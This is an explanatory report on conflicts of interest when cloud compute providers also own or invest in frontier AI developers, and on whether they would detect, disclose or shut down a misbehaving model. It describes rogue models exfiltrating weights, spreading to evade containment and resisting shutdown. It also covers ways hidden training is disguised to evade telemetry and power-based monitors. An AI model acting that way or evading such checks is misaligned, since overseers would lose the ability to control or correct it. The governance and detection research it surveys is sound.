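# Conflicts of interest when compute providers also build or own frontier AI models

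## Why would a compute provider be counted on to stop a misbehaving AI model?

A compute provider is a company that supplies large-scale computing power for training or running artificial intelligence, either to outside customers or to its own staff. The largest ones, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their parent companies also build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, or own part of the firms that build them. Google develops Gemini and holds shares in Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI. A compute provider can turn off the machines it runs, so many proposals for keeping AI under control give providers a role like policing. But a provider often earns money from the model it may have to turn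 off.

Training a frontier model takes a data centre, and so does running one for millions of users. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of machine learning quickly and in parallel. Few firms can pay for that up front, so most developers (the companies that train models and are responsible for their behaviour) rent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that the cloud partners of OpenAI and Anthropic own virtually all the compute those two developers use. It adds that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on chips their parent companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly want their own chips, so relying on other companies' hardware may become less common. For now, a frontier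 model's host, the compute provider whose machines it runs on, is nearly always a large technology company.

### The argument from compute share

A misbehaving model takes harmful or unauthorised actions that its developer did not intend. It is a rogue AI if it keeps operating against the wishes of the people responsible for it. However capable it is, a model is a program and needs hardware to run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power as the infrastructure an advanced AI would need to function at global scale.

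Most of the relevant data centres belong to a handful of lawful companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch converts every chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents, and its data omit some owners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

On the optimistic view, these two facts mean that the lawful owners of compute can refuse to rent to a rogue AI, cut off the machines it already occupies, and outmatch it by running far more defensive AI than it can run copies of itself.

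Refusal is the easiest part to get around. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor and restrict chips, notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among other providers or countries. A rogue AI also would not need much hardware to keep running. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, take five terabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so eight such servers would just about hold one copy, and people have rented servers of that kind without identity checks. If the big providers refuse, they limit how large a rogue AI can grow, but they probably do not keep the number of running copies at zero.

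Cutting off a model's compute works best while the model is still in one place. In the mildest class of incident that Gruetzemacher describes, isolating the system disrupts at most one data centre. The next class involves shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions. In the worst, governments turn off power and other critical infrastructure, harming perhaps billions of people who depend on it for food, water and medicine. These measures all depend on the authorities being able to reach the machines in question, but by then a capable model may have spread to consumer devices or left dormant copies that restart when containment is relaxed.

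The idea of outmatching has a more theoretical root in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano). It considers the premise that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. If that holds, and humans with well-behaved AI start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 99% of the influence. Christiano offered this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and it could fail in several ways. An AI could threaten to start a pandemic, for example, but humans could hardly make the same threat back, since they are the ones who would fall ill. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) offers a more practical version, in which models trained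 on both normal activity and known attacks spot anomalies and contain them in real time. Whoever has more chips can run more of these models. But a rogue AI with 1% of the resources has every reason to hide, and defenders can't use the other 99% against it until they detect it.

This last objection points to a premise the compute-share argument needs, which is that the holders of the compute will act promptly. Holding 71 per cent of the chips gives them the ability to stop a misbehaving model, but they still have to decide to use it.

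A compute provider needs to act quickly because its advantage over a misbehaving model may not last. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a capable system has just gained independence but still depends on identifiable computers and has no back-ups. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that once an uncontrolled AI can replicate and secure its own compute, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. A host is therefore most useful early on, but that is also when there is likely to be the least evidence against the model, and when it still looks like an ordinary workload that somebody is paying for.

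The concentration of compute makes it matter more whether providers would stop a misbehaving model. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on AI agents that hold permissions over computing infrastructure, restates the usual reasoning that a legitimate authority can observe and stop AI workloads because providers are few and identifiable. The paper then distinguishes the provider's control from the authority's, since a provider can keep full control of a population of AI agents after the lawful authority has lost it. Similarly, a single model might be easy to switch off but stay on because the company that controls it prefers to keep it running.

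### Four roles for the provider

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers verify the identity of customers who use compute on a large scale, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of the same year called for identity checks on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues, including several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, built on this work with a broader scheme in which compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The scheme is modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to keep records, verify who their customers are and act against illicit transfers. Airlines have comparable duties towards their passengers. There are far fewer providers able to host frontier AI than there are banks, which should make the scheme easier to supervise. The paper assigns compute providers four roles.

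As a *securer*, the provider protects the model's weights, its training data and the developer's other secrets from theft with locks, guards and firewalls. As a *record keeper*, it retains high-level information about who used how much compute. It already collects much of this for billing. After an incident, investigators could use the records to trace a system to the people who built or ran it.

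As a *verifier*, a compute provider checks that the customer is who it claims to be, that the job is of the declared type (such as training a model or serving one to users), and that the amount of computation matches what the developer reported. The provider might spot-check less risky work and monitor the rest continuously.

The *enforcer* restricts or withdraws compute. It can slow a workload, turn it off or close the customer's account, either to carry out a regulator's ruling or to enforce its own terms of service. One example from Heim and colleagues is disabling AI systems whose activity is "undesirable, uncontrollable, or in violation of regulations", such as an AI that behaves like a computer worm. Here the provider becomes a defender, an actor expected to find, contain or counter a rogue AI. They rated closing an account as highly feasible, and disabling a particular model as impossible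 at the time unless the provider could see the customer's code or data.

The paper's case study, Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force, but the four roles for compute providers do not depend on it. Heim and colleagues recognized from the start that a provider may not be independent of the AI developer it oversees, a problem that also exists without the order. They observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at the hyperscalers or in partnership with them, citing Microsoft's collaboration with OpenAI and Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google, and write that this creates complex challenges for oversight. In their account, the same duties still apply, and a technology company cannot escape them by labelling its usage "internal provisions" or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They leave the antitrust questions to others and expect their proposals to have only a limited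 effect on competition.

That rule settles who has to comply, but it does less to address their motives. A bank that blocks a suspicious transfer loses a fee and perhaps a client, but it does not usually own a share of the suspected money launderer or employ them. When the compute provider and the developer are the same firm, the people who verify work for the same employer as the people they verify, and the firm would have to cut off its own product.

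### Conflict of interest and the three kinds of host

Someone has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from the outcome of a judgement they are trusted to make. A judge who owns shares in the defendant has a conflict even if the ruling is fair, and the case usually goes to another judge.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Conflicts & Interests in AI*, quotes a looser definition from Wikipedia, under which a party has a conflict if it has several interests and serving one could mean working against another. He applies it to Amazon's talks about investing in OpenAI, and describes such entanglements as an old grey area of investing that AI firms' need for capital has almost eliminated. By that standard, almost every large company in the industry has a conflict. The narrower definition focuses on the judgement a party is entrusted to exercise. A landlord with no duty to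 inspect the premises has an interest in the rent but no conflict. A compute provider's financial interest becomes a conflict because the provider is also given the job of verifier and enforcer.

Most official attention so far has gone to competition. The FTC (2025), the US competition regulator, published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers. Shishene Jing, who worked on that inquiry, has since said that Nvidia has a conflict of interest because it sells AI labs their most important chips and also invests in some of those labs, which gives it a reason to favour the labs it has invested in. Jing adds that no public evidence suggests it has done so. The safety worry is instead that a provider might be lenient towards a model that ought to be stopped.

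A host's potential loss from stopping a model depends on its relationship to the developer. An *integrated provider* develops the model it hosts, as Google does with Gemini, so the company that controls the machines also gains or loses money and reputation through the model.

An *investor-host* owns part of a separate company whose model it hosts. Amazon and Google are the clearest examples. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, describes them as renting chips to Anthropic and reselling its models while also selling rival AI. Such a stake may give the investor no say in how the developer behaves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A partner with these shares gains when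 the developer prospers, but must rely on its contracts and its control of the machines to change the developer's behavior.

Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus that dependence on a few partners might create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute, according to *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀*, a Chinese-language news report (張, 2026). Anthropic's fear is that its compute providers will treat it too harshly, while a public that relies on those providers to stop a misbehaving model fears that they will be too lenient.

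An *arm's-length host* owns nothing in the developer and has only the rent at stake. The cloud company Akamai may be an example, provided it holds no Anthropic shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, enough to give even an arm's-length host a financial interest to protect. Akamai disclosed the tie in its filings, but Anthropic did not name it in its prospectus. Of the eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts that Cape Fear Advisors compared, only four appeared in both parties' filings, so an outsider cannot always tell what kind of host a model has.

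These labels describe a relationship between one host and one developer, so all three can apply to a single company. Google is an integrated provider for Gemini, an investor-host for Claude and an arm's-length host for AI firms that only rent its servers. Some cases fit the labels badly. SpaceX, for example, supplies computing power to Anthropic while its own AI arm develops Grok, a direct competitor of Claude. Jing worries both that SpaceX could use its leverage against Anthropic and that the income could make SpaceX less eager to compete. SpaceX might also leave a misbehaving Claude running to keep that income, or cut it off too readily because it is a rival.

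### Detecting, disclosing and shutting down

"Stopping" a dangerous model involves several decisions by the host. The standard sequence for handling incidents, as Gruetzemacher summarises it, is detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery. It has no separate step for informing anyone outside. When the host has a conflict of interest, informing outsiders should be a step of its own, and three acts should be considered separately.

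The host has to *detect* the misbehaviour, which depends partly on what its systems let it see and partly on whether it chooses to look. It has to *disclose* what it found to the developer, a public authority or other providers. And somebody has to *shut down* the model, or at least its harmful activity, in time to make a difference.

A compute provider could detect a problem with a model but tell no one while its engineers look for a fix that keeps the service running. It could also close the model's account without telling anyone and consider the matter finished. If the model had already copied itself to another provider, that provider would have no warning and would treat it as a new customer.

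## What do the compute providers own, and how much of their income depends on it?

A compute provider that switches off another company's model can lose money in four ways. If it holds *equity* in the developer, those shares may lose value. It may lose *rent*, because a developer running fewer models buys less computing power. It may lose *resale fees*, the cut it keeps when its cloud customers buy access to the model. And if its own software runs on the model (*product dependence*), it has to find a replacement.

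The table gives the main holdings as of December 2026. The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports them. The figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from Microsoft's latest quarterly filing, which 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) summarises. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites the Financial Times's figure for Amazon's stake in OpenAI. The value of Microsoft's stake is approximate because it is based on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in February, which Particle News reports.

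| Provider | Developer | Share held | Value | Voting rights | Developer's compute commitment | Provider's own competing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | $161 billion | None | At least $110 billion, 2026–2036 | Nova |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | $147 billion | None | About $121.3 billion, 2026–2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 24% | About $204 billion | Minority; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | $250 billion of Azure services | MAI |
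| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | $50 billion paid in | Minority; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips | Nova |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | About 1.3% in March 2026, more since | $5 billion paid in by March | Unclear | Part of a $389.9 billion total for four providers | MAI |
| Google | Google DeepMind | 100% | No separate valuation | Full control | Internal | None (Gemini is DeepMind's) |
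| SpaceX | xAI | 100% | No separate valuation | Full control | Internal | None (Grok is xAI's) |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | None known | None | None | Reportedly $1.25 billion a month through 2029 | Grok |

### Equity

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon and Google had together invested roughly $51 billion and had a paper gain of about $260 billion. At that price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $16 billion and Google's by about $15 billion.

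Amazon's exposure to Anthropic exceeds its 14.6% stake because it also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Amazon can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap it chose not to waive for the listing. If it converted them all, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic, and the extra shares would be worth roughly $128 billion at the offer price.

Both companies have already recorded much of the gain in their accounts. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on its private holdings, most of it on Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion. If Anthropic's value fell, both companies would record losses.

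Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, but the stake barely affected its latest quarterly profit. It held nearly 27% after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, about 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, its OpenAI investments added only $207 million to a quarterly net income of $36.6 billion. A year earlier they had reduced it by $3.1 billion. A scandal at OpenAI might therefore have little effect on Microsoft's next quarterly profit through this stake, though it would matter to shareholders who expect the stake to be sold one day.

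Amazon bought into OpenAI much later. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) described the terms in March as $15 billion up front and another $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions, one of which may have been a stock-market listing. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July. The investment was tied to cloud purchases from the start. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI said it planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designs, and Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in return. Some of Amazon's money therefore comes back to it as cloud revenue.

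Amazon and Microsoft now each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors. Siegler estimated in March that Microsoft's $5 billion had bought 1.3% of Anthropic, and Microsoft bought more in the private share sale that accompanied the listing. He also estimated that Nvidia owned about 4% of OpenAI and 2.6% of Anthropic. He sees these stakes as hedges in case the investors' own AI work fails.

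Owning shares in several AI developers probably weakens a compute provider's incentive to keep an unsafe model running, but strengthens its incentive to withhold information that would make all their models look dangerous. If Amazon shut down a misbehaving Claude model and the customers moved to ChatGPT, Amazon would recover a little of its loss through its OpenAI shares. But its stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI would lose value if the incident scared people away from AI in general or led to strict regulation of all frontier models.

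Google's relationship to DeepMind is simpler, because Google owns all of it. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended those talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

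If the founders had succeeded, Google might have had to deal with a separate body, with its own legal duties, when deciding whether to keep a model running. Instead, Gemini has no share price of its own, its payments for compute are transfers within one company, and everything it earns goes to Alphabet. An outsider cannot tell from published accounts how much Alphabet would lose if it had to withdraw the model.

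SpaceX is in a similar position with Grok, because it has owned Grok's developer, xAI, since February 2026. It apparently owns no part of Anthropic, so its interest in Claude is that of a compute supplier and a competitor.

### Rent

If Anthropic's minimum commitments were spread evenly over the contract terms, Amazon would receive $11 billion a year and Google about $16.5 billion. Anthropic owes these sums "regardless of actual usage", according to its prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts a total of at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including leased chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business account for $389.9 billion of the $475 billion.

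Excluding the Amazon and Google commitments, about $159 billion remains for Microsoft and SpaceX, but the split between them is unclear. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to The State of AI. Four full years at that rate would total $60 billion, so either Microsoft's share is around $100 billion or the SpaceX contract has grown since that report.

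A long shutdown of Claude would put the host's cloud income at risk as well as the share price, even though Anthropic has promised to pay regardless of usage. If Anthropic itself withdrew a faulty Claude model, it would still owe Amazon the minimum. (Whether Amazon could collect after cutting off the model itself depends on the termination terms.) But Anthropic has to earn the money first. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace Anthropic's cloud commitments equal about seven years of revenue. The roughly $131 billion it has on hand would carry it for a while, but much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

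In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving its models. A compute provider that stopped one deployed model could therefore keep most of its income from Anthropic, at least for some months. It would lose more by halting work on the next model, where a dangerous new capability would first appear.

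Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion, or about 11% of its revenue, in the quarter to 30 September 2026, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole of the previous fiscal year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) points out that the $10 billion was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices combined. At the end of September, OpenAI also owed Microsoft, which is one of its shareholders, $7.2 billion for transactions already completed.

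OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue varies with the part of the business measured. Azure's quarterly revenue was $33.17 billion, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). OpenAI would account for 30% of that if the whole $10 billion were payment for Azure, but the real share is lower because the $10 billion includes a cut of OpenAI's sales. Microsoft does not publish the split. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business is far higher, at around 70% according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), which relies on an analysis of the company's filings from the summer. But the investment newsletter techstock01 reports in *Microsoft* that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies.

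These figures are consistent, but the difference between them means it matters who inside Microsoft makes the decision. Microsoft as a whole could survive losing OpenAI as a customer, but an executive responsible for its AI revenue would lose most of that revenue. Such an executive is likely to be present when engineers report that an OpenAI model is behaving strangely.

Future income is more concentrated than present income. Microsoft publishes its backlog, the value of signed contracts that it has not yet turned into revenue. According to the investor metrics in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, the backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Rallies' *Microsoft Backlog Hits $627B, Azure Growth Steady at 39%, AI Revenue Soars* put OpenAI's share at 45% in the spring of 2026, which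 would be about $282 billion. The total rose to $678 billion by June, and techstock01 attributes all of that increase to customers other than frontier developers. If so, OpenAI's share had fallen to roughly 42%.

Rent may be a weaker motive than these sums suggest. Demand for AI computing has been running ahead of supply, so a host that cut off one developer could rent the same machines to another. It would lose the income from the months in between and perhaps some of the price. This argument is weaker for a customer as big as OpenAI, since few others could take over $250 billion of capacity, and it would fail if demand dropped. It does not apply to equity, because finding another customer for its Trainium chips would not restore any value Amazon lost on its Anthropic shares.

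### Resale fees and the provider's own products

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud provider keeps a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to the prospectus figures that Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic's revenue for the period was about $33 billion, so these sales came to about $14.6 billion.

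The fees are harder to see. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the full amount the customer paid as revenue and lists the provider's cut among its sales and marketing costs. According to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites, these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase is about half the minimum rent Amazon can expect over six months, though Amazon shares the fees with Google and Microsoft.

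Besides income, resale gives the provider information about the developer's business. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and sales terms on the platforms they run. Resale also makes the provider the company that customers call when the model stops working. A hospital or bank that bought Claude through its Amazon account would complain to Amazon and might reconsider its other business there.

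OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who put the rate at 20%, but neither company has confirmed it. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, the payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap that Particle News reports as $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, and Microsoft's revenue share would then earn it nothing from further ChatGPT revenue.

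The April agreement also removed a financial reason for Microsoft to understate how capable OpenAI's models were. Under the earlier terms, the payments Microsoft received depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies presented this as a gain in simplicity and certainty, but it also shows that two firms can remove a conflict of interest from a safety-relevant judgement by changing their contract.

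Other changes in April reduced the companies' obligations to each other. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, though it will normally release them first on Azure. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

Microsoft used that licence to build its Copilot assistants largely on OpenAI's models. The number of people using the office version rose by 50% in one quarter of 2026, according to Wheatley. If a fault in an OpenAI model required an immediate shutdown everywhere, Microsoft would have to switch off or downgrade its own product too. In practice, Microsoft is close to being an integrated provider for the copies of OpenAI's models that it runs under licence. Amazon depends on Claude in a similar way, though to a lesser extent, for its Alexa+ voice assistant.

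A provider depends less on another developer's models when it has a good substitute, which is one reason the hyperscalers develop their own. Amazon has Nova and Microsoft has its MAI series, though neither is among the strongest public models. Google's Gemini is, and Google sells it to many of the same businesses that buy Claude. Google could move customers from Claude to Gemini and might earn more from the sales even while its Anthropic shares fell. So a commercial tie does not necessarily bias a provider towards leniency.

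### What rights come with the money?

In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic), based on documents the agency had required the companies to hand over. The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and certain rights to a share of revenue. The developers had committed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The contracts also gave the cloud companies consultation, control and exclusivity rights, which varied by partnership.

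A consultation right requires the developer to consult the investor before making certain decisions. Control rights let the investor limit or block some of those decisions. Exclusivity terms, like those in Microsoft's first agreements with OpenAI, restrict the developer's use of competing clouds and its sales through them. The FTC staff also described exchanges of sensitive technical and business information, some of which would not be available to other companies.

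The staff worried that the partnerships could harm competition by restricting other firms' access to computing power and engineers, making it expensive for the developer to switch clouds, and giving the cloud company knowledge it could use against its partner. The same rights also bear on whether a host would act on a dangerous model. A host that receives technical information from the developer has a better chance of noticing trouble than one that sees only machines and bills, and less excuse if it then does nothing. The more it costs to switch clouds, the more seriously a developer has to take its host's wishes, whether the host objects to a model or wants to keep selling.

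Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry when she chaired the FTC, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic writes in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and calls the conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warns that these companies may put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, favour competitors they have invested in, or learn things about its operations that help their own AI businesses. PitchBook (2026) had raised a related concern for investors, that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest revenue counterparties, so a retreat by either would hurt it twice.

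A securities lawyer has good reason to list the risk that a host treats Anthropic badly, since that could cost shareholders money. The lawyer has less reason to list the risk that a host is too lenient with Anthropic's models, because leniency would not lower the share price until something went wrong, and the harm would fall mainly on people who own no shares.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, examined the same three partnerships and did not open an in-depth investigation into any of them. It can review a deal if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy and the companies pass a test of size or market share. In September 2024 it decided that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British business was too small. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence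 over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded its review of Microsoft and OpenAI. It believed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it did not believe that this had since grown into actual control, the only change that would have counted as a new merger.

The CMA was deciding whether it had jurisdiction. It did not find that the partnerships were harmless, and it had no reason to consider whether Microsoft would switch off a misbehaving model. It made all three decisions before Anthropic signed the 2026 commitments to Amazon and Google.

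### Minority stakes and control

The regulators' caution fits a widespread view that a minority stake without votes gives the investor little power and so should not cause much concern. There is good evidence that such a stake gives little power. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic generally become voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon cannot gain votes by waiting.

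Anthropic's founders and a trust control the company, and neither answers to Amazon. According to Anthropic's S-1 registration statement, a company set up by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's structure also limits Microsoft's control, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of the company in which Microsoft holds shares.

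This separation is valuable for safety. If Anthropic's leaders wanted to withdraw a dangerous model, neither Amazon nor Google could use its shares to outvote them, though a provider with a controlling stake might be able to.

As Anthropic's host, Amazon decides, within its contracts, what its own staff investigate, whom they notify and which servers in its data centres they turn off. It needs no votes at Anthropic to make these decisions, and as a shareholder it gains or loses by them. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of Amazon's stake by $16 billion.

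Other fields treat ownership as a conflict of interest even when it brings no control. A US federal judge who owns any shares in one of the parties must step aside. American securities rules bar an accounting firm from auditing a company in which it has any direct investment, including non-voting shares, because the firm would lose money by writing an honest but damaging report.

The lack of votes may make the hosting decision more important. A shareholder with influence could press the developer to fix a model, delay its release or replace managers who ignored a warning. Amazon and Google gave up that route when they accepted non-voting shares in Anthropic. Their remaining leverage is their contracts and control of the machines, but using either against Anthropic could reduce the value of their shares.

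## What can a compute provider see of the models it hosts, and what may it switch off?

A host's financial interest in a model makes little difference if the host cannot tell that the model is misbehaving or has no right to stop it. What the host can see and do depends mostly on the service it provides. It may rent a cluster to a developer that runs its own software there, sell access to a developer's model through the host's platform (as Amazon does with Bedrock and Microsoft with Foundry), or run a model it built itself.

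### Rented clusters

On a rented cluster, the developer controls the software, and the host mostly sees how the machines are used. It knows from billing who the customer is and how many machines they used for how long. To maintain the machines, it also measures their power use and the traffic between them, and some providers record how busy each chip is. Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and found that they often already collect such data to understand customers' workloads and run them more efficiently. The host is normally not allowed to access the code, training data or model. In its standard customer agreement, AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law.

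A host can learn a good deal from these outward signs. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, the chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to or from the internet. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, looks different. By 2024, researchers had built classifiers that recognised types of AI workload with about 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this was good enough, because a 5% error rate could mean many false reports to a regulator and because the researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves under controlled conditions.

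Later experiments also covered customers who disguise their workloads. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine built-in readings from Nvidia chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. Over five rounds, they then devised disguises and retrained the classifier to detect them. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when the classifier had not been trained on them.

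The classifier produces a probability, so whoever uses it has to choose a threshold for acting. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low threshold, to catch every training run, and a compute provider to choose a higher one, to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A provider would have that preference even if it owned no shares in the customer.

Chip readings are also weak evidence against a host, because they pass through software controlled by whoever operates the machine. A regulator could not safely rely on them to check on a host, though a host could use them to check on a tenant. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a way around this problem, which is to clamp a current probe around the power cables. In a test on a single Nvidia H200, five seconds of current measurements were enough to distinguish training,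 inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The methods tried for disguising the workload slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The most successful disguise inserted small updates to a few added weights between long stretches of ordinary inference. A detector trained without examples of it caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. That rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of prohibited training, including training hidden by five disguises.

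The newer results suggest that power monitoring alone can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, at least on one chip in a laboratory. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said that it could not. It is still unknown whether the method works across a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

But all these methods were built to find hidden training, while a host worried about a misbehaving model needs to know what the model is doing. Writing malware and helping with homework are both inference, and a model's power draw is unlikely to show which one it is doing. Workload classification could help enforce a limit on training runs, but it would be much less useful for catching a finished model that has started to act against its developer's wishes.

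The host might still notice side effects. Providers meter the data that leaves a cluster, so copying out five terabytes of weights would leave a record. But if a developer moves far more than that every day, both the developer and its host could easily miss it. Google lists stolen credentials, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing among the abuses it looks for on its cloud, and a rogue AI trying to gather money and machines might use any of these.

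But each provider can see only its own machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises assuming that workloads from seemingly unrelated cloud customers may be parts of one actor's larger job. A rogue AI that rented a few servers from each of several companies would look like a small customer to each of them.

A developer's most advanced models usually run on rented clusters for months before outsiders can buy access. Anthropic spends far more on developing models than on serving them, so most of the computing it pays for probably goes to work whose content its hosts cannot read.

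### Models sold through the provider's platform

When a hospital uses Claude through Bedrock, its prompts and Claude's answers pass through Amazon's systems. Whether anyone keeps or reads them depends on the model and the customer's contract. The table draws on AWS's *Data retention* page, Google's documentation, and material Microsoft published in 2025 about its OpenAI service. The entry for Claude on Foundry combines Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* with a report by InfoQ (2026).

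| Platform and model | Prompts and outputs kept or checked | Who may review them |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | None kept | Nobody |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Google: Claude Fable and Mythos; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All, for up to 30 days | Google and the developer |
| Google: most Gemini models | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Google |
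| Foundry: Claude | Anthropic runs the model and handles the data | Anthropic, for flagged content |
| Azure: OpenAI models | A sample of flagged content | Software, and sometimes Microsoft staff |

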